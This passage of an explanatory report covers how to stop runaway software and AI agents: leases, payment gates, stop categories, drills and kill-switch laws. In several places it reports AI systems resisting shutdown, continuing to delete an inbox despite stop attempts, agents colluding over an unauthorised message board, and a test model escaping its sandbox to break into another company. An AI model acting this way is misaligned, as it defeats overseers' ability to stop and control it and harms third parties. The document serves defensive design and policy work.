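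The people who depend on a shared service are often far from its operators, who can't easily list everyone a shutdown would affect. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the Microsoft failure affected hospitals, transit agencies, governments and universities in Canada, and that a British trade union described a "serious impact" on health care. In the June 2025 outage, Google's own status page went down, so the company took about an hour to post its first report. Some customers also lost the monitoring they would have used to find out what was wrong.

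Stopping a live system also creates a backlog. Suppose a service normally runs at 80 percent of its capacity and operators turn it off for two hours while requests collect in a queue. When it restarts, only 20 percent of its capacity is free for the backlog, so catching up takes eight hours. AWS had a similar delay in December 2021. At 12:35 pm, operators stopped one service's message delivery to relieve the congested network. They turned delivery back on two hours later, but messages continued to arrive late until 6:40 pm.

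### Why operators hesitate

An operator who suspects a runaway has to compare the cost of stopping with the cost of letting it run while finding out more. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *R* the harm it does each minute, *T* the number of minutes needed to find out, and *S* the cost of stopping. If a real fault will require a stop in the end anyway, stopping at once is cheaper on average when:

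`p × R × T > (1 − p) × S`

An operator who suspects a fault should stop the system immediately if the harm this would avoid, multiplied by the probability of a real fault, is greater than the cost of stopping a healthy system, multiplied by the probability that there is no fault. Suppose a stop costs $1 million, checking takes 20 minutes, and a real fault would cost $10 million a minute, about the rate at which Knight Capital lost money in 2012. Then the operator should stop if the chance of a real fault is above about 0.5 percent. If the fault would cost only $1,000 a minute, the operator should check first unless that chance is above about 98 percent.

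Real operators rarely have these numbers. The harm from stopping is usually clear because customers complain at once, but the harm from continuing may still be invisible. Knight's staff could see trades piling up, but their screen showed neither the limits nor the source. Whoever orders a shutdown also takes the blame for a false alarm, and nobody can easily prove that a shutdown prevented a disaster.

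Operators also have good reasons for caution. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) includes among the permanent causes of outages both the subsystems that engineers add for reliability and the changes they make to deal with an operational problem. Knight's attempted repair and the redirected traffic at Microsoft are examples of such changes. AWS explained that its recovery in December 2021 was slow partly because many customers' programs were still working normally, and its engineers were "extremely deliberate" to avoid harming them. In October 2025 they were again careful to avoid causing further problems, because they had no established way to restart the lease manager.

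AWS's caution protected customers whose programs were still running. Knight lost more money every minute its staff spent looking for the cause, and it could have stopped the trading by disconnecting from the market before anyone understood the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

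## Designing a stop that leaves the system safe

Disconnecting from the market would have been safe for Knight Capital, because it would have stopped the firm from buying unwanted shares. Some other systems do more harm when they are off than when they are running with a fault. Designers therefore have to choose the safe state, the condition in which the stopped system does the least harm, before building the control that puts the system in that state.

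### Choosing a safe state

For the engine that pays suppliers' invoices, the safe state is off, because a late payment is easier to put right than a duplicate one. A crane, however, has to stop and hold its load in place. The European Union's new machinery regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires that a load not fall freely even if the power fails or the operator stops working the machine.

A system that depends on outside settings can return to the last ones that worked. Google's policy engine crashed repeatedly in June 2025 because it had no code to handle a policy with blank fields. An engine that rejected such a policy and kept the previous one could have gone on checking requests. But the old settings may be wrong. If the new policy cancelled a dismissed employee's access, the old one would still let them in.

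When some work has to continue after a shutdown, a simpler backup can take over. If a heater's rule engine fails in winter, switching the heater off may freeze the pipes, and leaving it on may overheat the building. Handing control to a mechanical thermostat avoids both.

The safest state to stop in depends on what the system protects. The electric lock on a fire exit should open when it loses power, so people can get out. This is fail-safe design, in which a fault or the loss of a control signal moves the system to its safe state. The lock on a store of dangerous drugs should stay shut when the power fails, which engineers call fail-secure or fail-closed. Many doors combine the two, with an outside handle that stays locked and an inside handle that always works.

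Train brakes are fail-safe. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds them off, and each carriage has its own reservoir of compressed air to apply them. If the pipe splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and the brakes go on without any command from the driver.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so some of its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. An automatic landing system may run the same calculation on three computers. If one result differs from the other two, the system rejects it. If the remaining two later differ, the system can't determine which is wrong, so it disengages and the pilots take over.

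Extra copies of a rule engine don't protect against runaway inference. Three engines with the same two heater rules would all oscillate at 20 degrees, so voting among them would not reveal a fault. The backup needs different, simpler rules, preferably with a proof that they stop.

A machine may also have to keep working for a few seconds before it reaches the safe state. Under the EU regulation, if power-assisted steering loses power, the driver must still be able to steer until the machine stops.

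One engine can control several devices with different safe states. When a building's engine stops, the fire exits should unlock, the drug storeroom should stay locked, the heater should switch to its thermostat, and any running sprinkler should stay on, because water damage usually costs less than a fire that starts again.

### Why the stop belongs outside the reasoner

A programmer could write the stop as an ordinary rule. Suppose the heater's engine has the rule "if an operator has asked for a stop, halt the engine", with the default priority of zero. The two heater rules have a priority of 10, and the room is at 20 degrees.

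1. While the engine is alternating between the warm rule and the save rule, the operator adds the fact "stop requested".
2. The stop rule matches, and the engine puts the match on the agenda.
3. One of the heater rules also has a match. The engine fires that one because its priority is higher.
4. This firing gives the other heater rule a match, also with a priority of 10, and the engine returns to step 3.

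The stop rule never fires. Giving it the highest priority solves the problem here, as long as nobody adds a rule with a higher one. Priority doesn't help with the bank's rule about money that travels in a circle, because the engine can spend days matching before it fires any rule. In some versions, priority may not determine the firing order. In JBoss' *Block fireUntilHalt when a fact is inserted/updated/retracted*, a user reported that Drools 5.1.1, in its active mode, began firing as soon as any rule matched, before it had found the other matches.

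Drools also has a halt command. According to JBoss' *Add halt/run commands*, programmers can call it from a rule or from the application that runs the engine, and a call from the application doesn't have to wait on the agenda. But according to JBoss' *Package org.kie.api.runtime.rule*, the engine finishes the current rule's action before it stops, so an endless loop in that action prevents the halt.

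Replacing the faulty rules in a running engine can fail too. Red Hat's *Hang with FireUntilHalt and updateToVersion* describes a bug, fixed in 2021, in which a command to install a new version of the rules hung if a slow rule action was running.

A kill switch has to work without relying on the engine it stops. It acts on something the engine needs but doesn't control, such as its process, its power supply, its network connection or its permission to use the bank. It also needs a separate control path. Cloudflare's and OpenAI's engineers lost time when their controls ran through the systems that had failed.

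A message telling a language-model agent to stop has the same weakness as a stop rule, because it is only more text that the model may or may not act on. The America First Policy Institute recounts a 2026 case in which an agent began deleting the entire email inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. The agent continued despite many attempts to stop it, and by her account she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. In some tests, learned models have also interfered with their own shutdown.

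### How machines stop

Makers of industrial machinery distinguish three kinds of stop, which an international standard, IEC 60204-1, numbers 0, 1 and 2. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines them for robots:

- **Category 0.** The robot loses power immediately.
- **Category 1.** The robot comes to a controlled stop and then loses power.
- **Category 2.** The robot comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

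The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Category 0 removes power soonest, but a heavy arm may overshoot or strain its joints. Category 1 is gentler but slower. wenglor's *Stop Category* allows either in an emergency but rules out category 2, which is only for changing the machine's operating mode. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can move again if its control system is faulty.

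In software, a forced kill corresponds to a category 0 stop. Kubernetes' usual shutdown corresponds to a category 1 stop, because it sends the program a stop signal and kills it only if it is still running at the deadline. The deadline matters because a controlled stop relies on the program that may be at fault.

The halt command in Drools corresponds to category 2. It leaves the waiting matches on the agenda, so another call resumes the engine where it stopped. That is convenient for maintenance, but a single call would also set a runaway engine running again.

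### Dead man's switches and leases

Most kill switches fail if the stop signal doesn't arrive. A dead man's switch avoids this by letting the machine run only while a signal continues. A lawnmower stops when the user lets go of a lever, and a motorboat stops when the driver falls overboard and pulls out a cord clipped to the life jacket. Emergency stop buttons often use the same principle. Current flows through the button while the machine runs, and pressing the button breaks the circuit. A broken wire also breaks the circuit, so it causes a needless stop instead of disabling the button.

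People can defeat a dead man's switch, for example by taping down the lever. In software, the equivalent mistake is a script that approves every renewal automatically.

A lease gives a program permission to act that expires unless the program renews it, much like a dead man's switch. Because somebody outside the program can refuse the renewal, a lease can stop a runaway engine that a watchdog timer misses. The timer only tests whether a program is still responding, and a runaway engine can respond normally.

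Suppose the invoice system has a lease service, which grants the engine permission for 30 seconds at a time, and a payment gate, a small program that every payment must pass through to reach the bank. The engine asks to renew its lease every nine seconds. To stop it, an operator tells the lease service to refuse renewals. The engine should stop when it receives the refusal, but if it doesn't, the gate rejects its payments once the lease has expired.

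The gate should check the lease because the engine's own check can be out of date by the time it acts. The engine might check the lease with one second left, freeze for a minute while the machine is busy, and then send the payment. The gate rejects the payment because the lease has expired. Numbering the leases also protects against old copies of the engine. If the new copy holds lease 8, the gate rejects anything sent under lease 7.

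### How long a runaway can continue

The longest time that payments can continue after the operator gives the order is:

`lease length + clock error + longest action`

In this example, the gate's clock may be one second behind the lease service's, and a payment can take up to four seconds to go through.

1. The lease service renews the lease just before the operator's order, so the lease has 30 seconds left.
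2. The gate's clock is slow, so the gate accepts payments for 31 seconds.
3. A payment that enters in the last instant takes another four seconds, which makes 35.

A runaway engine that sends two payments a second can complete 70 payments in the 35 seconds after the operator orders it to stop. Eight of them were already on their way when the operator gave the order, and the other 62 entered the gate afterwards. At $5,000 each, the 70 payments total $350,000.

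A shorter lease reduces this. With a five-second lease, the payments end within 10 seconds and number at most 20. But the engine then has to renew every few seconds, and a short network fault stops it.

A spending cap at the gate limits the damage without shortening the lease. Suppose the company normally pays no more than five invoices a minute, and the gate accepts at most 10 invoices, or $50,000, in any 60 seconds. The last payments that can still go through all enter the gate within 35 seconds, so the cap limits them to 10 instead of 70.

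The cap matters even more before anyone notices the fault. If operators take ten minutes to give the order to stop, the engine can send about 1,260 payments, worth $6.3 million, before its lease runs out without the cap, but at most 110, worth $550,000, with it. Adding a daily limit would also protect the company overnight, when nobody is watching.

The cap needs to cover both the number of payments and their total value, since one huge payment or many tiny ones could slip past a single limit. The gate should also keep the count, because restarting the engine might otherwise reset it. A cap also delays legitimate work. At ten payments a minute, a month-end batch of 3,000 invoices takes five hours, so an authorized person has to be able to raise the limit for a set period.

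### Slowing, pausing and cutting off

Operators don't have to choose between letting the engine run and killing it. They can take a series of steps, each more drastic than the last:

| Step | What operators do to the invoice engine | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Lower the gate's limit from ten payments a minute to one | Wrong payments continue, though fewer |
| Pause | Halt the engine between firings and keep its memory | An endless loop inside a rule's action prevents the halt |
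| Finish current work | Stop the supply of new invoices and let the engine complete those it has | If the loop is in the current work, it never finishes |
| Revoke access | Refuse the lease and cancel the engine's credentials | The engine can keep using the processor and may leave an invoice half processed |
| Cut power | Kill the process or turn off the machine | The contents of memory disappear, including evidence of which rules were firing |

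Each of the gentler steps needs a deadline, after which the next step starts automatically. The order of the steps also depends on the harm. If the engine is sending out millions of dollars a minute, operators should revoke its payment access before killing the process, because a supervisor may restart the engine within seconds, and the new copy can't pay anyone without that access.

Revoking access works only if operators know everything the engine can use. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, who advises companies to list all their agents and give each one an identity, so they can revoke its access to particular resources. Cancelling a password shared by ten programs stops all ten.

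The stop must also cover programs that the engine has started. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* recommends giving an agent that works on a network a credential that expires at the end of the maintenance window, and applying the same limits to any task it delegates. Without those limits on delegated tasks, Ash's two monitoring programs in *Agents of Chaos* could keep their access after Ash had lost its own.

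### Keeping a stopped system stopped

A machine that restarts unexpectedly can injure the person repairing it. The EU machinery regulation prohibits unexpected starts when power or a network connection returns. It also requires switches that cut a machine off from all its energy sources. These switches must be lockable if reconnection could endanger somebody, so that a technician can lock the switch off and carry the key while working inside the machine.

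The software equivalent is a stored record that the engine must stay stopped. The supervisor checks it before starting a new copy, and the gate checks it before accepting a payment. Only a person can clear the record, which includes who set it and why. If the gate can't read the record, it should treat the engine as stopped. A failure of the record store therefore also stops payments, which is acceptable here but would not be in a hospital's alarm system.

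Operators also have to remove whatever set off the fault. If an invoice has made the engine fail three times, the queue can move it to a separate list for a person to examine, instead of passing it to the next copy. When the engine returns, the gate can raise its limit in stages, from one payment a minute to ten, because releasing the whole backlog at once could cause a self-sustaining overload.

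### Repairing half-finished work

A fixed reference for each payment lets a new copy of the engine continue safely after a forced kill, provided the bank supports it:

1. The engine records in its database that it is about to pay invoice 418, under the reference "invoice 418".
2. It sends the instruction to the bank with that reference.
3. It records the bank's reply.

If the new copy finds a record of the payment but no reply, it sends the same instruction again with the same reference. A bank that already has a payment under that reference returns the earlier result and does not pay twice. The bank has to keep references for longer than the longest outage.

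The payment reference must come from the invoice rather than from the attempt. If a faulty rule then tries to pay invoice 418 a thousand times, the bank pays once. If the engine instead generates a new reference for each attempt, the bank treats every attempt as a separate payment.

When a job has several steps, recovery may have to undo them. Suppose an order system reserves the goods, charges the customer and then books a van, and an operator stops it after the charge. The recovery program can use the log to book the van, or it can refund the customer and then release the goods. A refund can fail too, so the recovery program needs to log its own steps. The system should send the confirmation email last because nobody can take it back.

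Software that can always recover from its log doesn't need a separate shutdown procedure. Operators stop this "crash-only" software by killing it, and it runs its recovery code every time it starts. The recovery code therefore gets regular use, while an elaborate shutdown routine might run for the first time in an emergency. Operators can also use the quickest kind of stop without worrying about lost work.

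A crash-only rule engine has to save its facts, its agenda and a list of the matches it has already fired. Without that list, it loses refraction and may fire every rule again on old facts after a restart, including the rules that send payments. Saving after every firing is slow, so an engine could save after every thousand firings and repeat at most a thousand after a crash, as long as those firings changed only its own store of facts.

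Restoring the engine's full state after a stop also restores the conditions that caused the loop. For example, if an operator kills the heater engine and it reloads the same facts at the same temperature, it will start to oscillate again. To prevent this, someone has to change a rule or a fact, or restore a state saved before the fault and then hold back the input that caused it.

### Testing the stop

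An automatic stop can fail when it is needed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that in September 2026 an automatic safety switch did not go off during a training exercise at OpenAI, and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Without a cap, the invoice engine could send 18,000 payments in the same length of time.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation tells the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The article says the drill must also cover agents working as a team, and cites an investigation by the testing group METR into OpenAI research agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them had exchanged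 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, which tests of one agent at a time could have missed.

Tsipursky describes how a broadband company could run a drill for stopping an AI agent. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notice to a supplier and an account update that waits in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Because a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence, someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

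A drill on the invoice system could use a test account at the bank and start a deliberate loop. It should measure the time from the operator's stop order to the last payment that reaches the bank. If that is more than 35 seconds, something in the sum is wrong, perhaps because an action takes longer than expected. The drill should also include a restart, to check that the stopped engine stays stopped, and a case in which the operators' usual login doesn't work.

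It takes many drills to show that a stop is reliable. A stop that works 30 times out of 30 could still have a failure rate of nearly 10 percent, since one that fails one time in ten would pass 30 drills in a row about 4 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with similar confidence takes about 300 drills, so companies need to automate most of them. Automated drills don't test whether people know the emergency procedure, and in 2019 few of Cloudflare's engineers had practised theirs.

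### The NCSC's advice on agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on controlling AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is interim and formal guidance will replace it.

The NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than ending the agent's process. The NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. The agent's loop can't continue without the model, but programs the agent has already started may not need it, so the network restriction matters too.

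How operators cut those connections depends on how the agent runs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of network access. An agent at level 1 can reach the whole internet, one at level 2 can reach only an approved list of addresses, and one at level 3 can reach only the model. At level 4, the agent has no outside connection because the model runs inside the same sandbox, a closed environment that controls what the agent can reach. Operators can isolate a level 3 agent completely by cutting one connection, but at level 4 they have to stop the sandbox itself.

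The advice also covers agents' instructions, which should make clear when an agent must stop and ask a person. Operators may have to repeat these instructions during long tasks, because compaction can drop them from the history. The NCSC warns against relying on instructions alone, since an agent may interpret them in unexpected ways.

Several of its other recommendations make a stop more effective. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that operators can cut off one agent without affecting the others. A named person or group should be responsible for what each agent does. Logs should be impossible to alter where possible. Organisations may want to run agents only during office hours at first, when somebody can intervene, and add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

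"Immediately" can't be tested until it is defined as a specific length of time. A company could take the worst-case time for its own system, such as the 35 seconds for the invoice engine, and decide whether the damage possible in that time is acceptable.

### False alarms, attackers and hesitation

A stop that triggers too easily causes outages. Suppose one lease renewal in a hundred fails for ordinary reasons. The invoice engine requests about 9,600 renewals a day, so if a single failure ended the lease, the engine would stop about 96 times a day. A 30-second lease leaves time for three attempts, at 9, 18 and 27 seconds. All three would fail about one time in a million, stopping the engine about once every hundred days.

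This calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated, but a network fault that lasts half a minute would make all three attempts fail. The lease service can also fail. In AWS's October 2025 outage, an expired lease only prevented new launches. A designer can similarly block payments when a lease expires but let reading and checking continue.

Automatic stops can use voting among monitors. If a single monitor raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred, a system that stops only when at least two of three such monitors agree would stop falsely about once in nine years. If each monitor also misses one real fault in a hundred, the voting system would miss fewer faults than a single monitor. The monitors have to be independent, for example by measuring different things, such as the number of payments, their total value and the share that go to the same supplier.

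Attackers could use a stop control to shut a company down. They gain less if the control can only move the system to its safe state. Misusing the invoice system's switch, for example, delays payments but can't send any. The danger is greater when turning a system off removes a defence. An attacker with access to Cloudflare's switch in 2019 could have left its customers without that firewall, so a switch like that should turn on a simpler filter in the firewall's place. Companies can also give each engine its own switch with a separate login, and require two people to approve a company-wide stop. One person should be able to order a pause, and a restart should need more authority than a stop.

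IT Brew asks whether an agent that escapes its limits could also disable its kill switch. With a lease, damage to the lease service stops the agent. An agent could still defeat the lease by renewing it itself, so the engine's identity should have no rights over the lease service or the gate. The NCSC warns that agents might find weaknesses in their controls and advises using several layers of isolation.

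Companies may also disagree about who can shut down an agent. IT Brew gives the example of an agent built into business software, where either the supplier or the customer's head of technology might have the authority. The two companies need to settle this in the contract, because the supplier may not see the harm and the customer may not have the controls to stop the agent.

Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch for AI is "near impossible" today. He recommends that companies control their own agents and keep out other people's. The controls in the invoice example are all local in this sense, and the company in that example can install most of them without anyone else's agreement.

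Operators may still hesitate to press a switch they are allowed to use. In the earlier example of a fault that does $1,000 of harm a minute, a $1 million stop was worth ordering at once only if a real fault was about 98 percent likely. If the system also has a pause that costs only $1,000, the threshold for pausing is about 5 percent. Drills let operators measure what each step costs. Managers can then write down in advance what justifies a pause, such as more than 20 payments rejected by the gate within an hour, so that nobody has to defend the decision alone afterwards.

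## Laws and proposals that require a stop control

The NCSC's advice on agents is voluntary, and in most industries a company may legally run a rule engine that it has no reliable way to stop. Financial trading is an exception, because brokers in the United States and investment firms in the European Union have had to control automated orders for years. The EU has since written a stop requirement into its AI law, and in 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several more such requirements.

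| Text | Who operates the stop | Does it cover a rule engine? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | The broker | Yes, if its orders go to an exchange | In force |
| EU trading rule | The investment firm, or sometimes the exchange | Yes, if it makes trading decisions | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People appointed by the organisation using the system | Only if it counts as AI and has a high-risk use | Adopted, with a postponed starting date |
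| US AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, if necessary on a government order | No | In a House committee |
| US Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation running the agent | Unclear | Not passed |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Unclear | Not passed |
| California's executive order | Undecided | Undecided | An expert panel is to consider a switch |

### Trading rules

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. A broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is outside set limits, or if it looks like a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must manage these controls itself, so a customer with a runaway trading program can't loosen them.

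Like the payment gate in the invoice example, the rule limits what a program can send out, whatever is happening inside it. It doesn't mention a kill switch. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, and the charges show what the rule requires of a firm. Knight had no check just before the market to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. With 212 customer orders going in and millions coming out, even a crude comparison would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight's review of its controls had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

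Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it lost on the trades, so the loss was a much stronger reason than the penalty to install better controls. The rule is more useful for protecting people who have no say in a firm's software, such as other traders in the same shares.

Since January 2018, an EU trading rule has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest. Compliance staff must have access to the control or be able to reach someone who does at any time. Exchanges must have a similar function, which they can use when a firm is technically unable to cancel its own orders.

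Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and a program that is still running can send new orders. The same EU regulation therefore requires a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm chooses this number, however, and the throttle offers little protection if it is too high.

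Both trading rules set the same requirements for an expert system and a learned model that do the same trading, because neither rule depends on how a program reaches its decisions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires a stop control only for AI systems in high-risk uses. These include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, screening job applicants and acting as a safety component in an electricity supply. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The organisation using the system must appoint competent people to operate the control. The Act sets no maximum stopping time and doesn't define a safe state, so designers have to work out both for each system.

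The original starting date was 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

A rule engine has to meet the requirement only if it is an AI system under the Act. The definition covers a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the definition, includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, but excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

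These passages are hard to reconcile, because people wrote all the rules in most expert systems. If that were enough to exclude a system, the logic-based category would be almost empty. A more sensible reading is that the Act excludes programs that carry out fixed instructions and includes programs that draw conclusions by combining rules. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support this reading. They name expert systems and inference engines as AI techniques, list chaining among the operations such systems use, and give an early medical diagnosis system as an example. They exclude basic data processing, such as filtering a database by fixed criteria. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts have the final say.

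On this reading, a firewall that checks each packet against an ordered list is almost certainly outside the definition. Mortgage eligibility, one of the uses Apache KIE lists for Drools, could fall on either side. A program that approves anyone with a high enough income and no missed payments follows a checklist. A program that uses several hundred rules taken from experienced lenders to draw conclusions about an applicant's job security and debts, and then combines those conclusions, is much closer to an expert system. It would need a stop control because assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Both programs could run on the same engine, so the classification depends more on the rule set than on the software.

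Who writes the rules may also matter. If a language model drafts them, as in the AutoIoT research on home automation, people no longer define them alone, and even a short checklist might lose its exclusion. The recital doesn't address rules that a model writes and a person approves.

This boundary has little to do with the risk of runaway inference. The two heater rules oscillate at 20 degrees whether or not they legally count as AI. The engine that pays suppliers is also exempt from the duty, even if it counts as AI, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that installs stops only where Article 14 requires them could leave its most dangerous rule engine without one.

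### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. The Commerce Department had already used export controls a month earlier to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

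The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write rules within 90 days. Companies covered by the rules would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the whole system down

DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated steps to take when there is evidence of a credible risk of a serious incident. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, and shutting it down. They resemble the steps for stopping the invoice engine, which range from lowering its payment limit to cutting its power.

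Normally the company would operate these controls. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use them if the Secretary determines that a serious incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, and a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and appeal to a federal court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

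*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter of the bill, as saying that the government could act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". This is broader than the emergency power in the bill's text, which lets the Secretary issue an order only after an incident has happened. A model pursuing an unintended goal would count as an incident even before it did any damage. Under the bill, evidence of a credible risk instead triggers the graduated steps, up to a full shutdown, that DHS may require companies to be able to take.

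An ordinary rule engine is far outside the bill's scope. The bill covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Writing a rule set takes people's time but almost no computing power.

A language-model agent is different because its loop calls a model that may be large enough for the requirement to apply. A small company running an agent wouldn't have to install a switch, but the supplier of such a model would have to be able to suspend the company's account. Suspending it would end the agent's loop, but not any programs the agent had already started.

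The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. Supporters could reply that breaking into another company was not part of the test, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill.

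The official record of the U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, and Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be friendlier, because Democrats will control both chambers and Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump could still veto the bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

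A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work in an emergency. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this power would cover a model's development and internal use if they present "an imminent catastrophic risk". It could therefore apply to an unreleased model like the one at OpenAI before any damage occurs. Lau and colleagues report that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

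### The September proposals

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, concerns organisations that run agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. For everyone else, the standards would be guidance.

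Under this bill, the stop belongs to the organisation whose systems the agent uses, as the lease and the payment gate do in the invoice example. Whether a rule engine counts as an agent depends on the final definition. WLRN describes agents as AI software that performs tasks without human supervision. The invoice engine works unsupervised, but people might not call it AI. The sponsors said they introduced the bill on the day of their announcement, but a week later WLRN still listed it as awaiting formal introduction. In November, Crowell & Moring included it among the proposals likely to come up in the next Congress.

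The AI Emergency Button Act came closest to a vote. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy tried on 16 September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the companies decide whether to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, objecting that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

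Paul's example is relevant to rule-based systems because checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations is a typical use of if-then rules. Turning off the software could do more harm than leaving it on with a minor fault, so a stop would have to hand the checking to a pharmacist or a simpler program. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem with its thresholds. A law without thresholds would have to define a safe state or leave the definition to designers, as the EU does.

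California is considering a kill switch for advanced AI systems but has not committed to requiring one. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that set up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch as one option. About two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a state bill that would have required such switches.

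### The dispute over a universal switch

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that developers should not sell systems they can't stop, and that no US law currently prevents them from doing so. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that good stop controls would let companies deploy agents sooner and in riskier work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security accepts that a switch alone wouldn't make AI secure, but values it as a minimum that customers can check themselves instead of trusting suppliers' claims.

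Critics doubt that anyone could find every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Computer Weekly quotes another critic, Marlin, who points out that criminals can run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any US order. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz doubted that a universal switch was possible and compared it with trying to shut down the internet globally.

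This objection is strong against a switch for AI in general or for models that anyone can download. It is weaker against one for a model that runs only on its developer's servers or on a few cloud companies' machines, because the developer and those companies control every copy. It hardly applies to a single deployed rule engine. The company may run several copies, but if every payment has to pass through one gate, the company can stop them all there.

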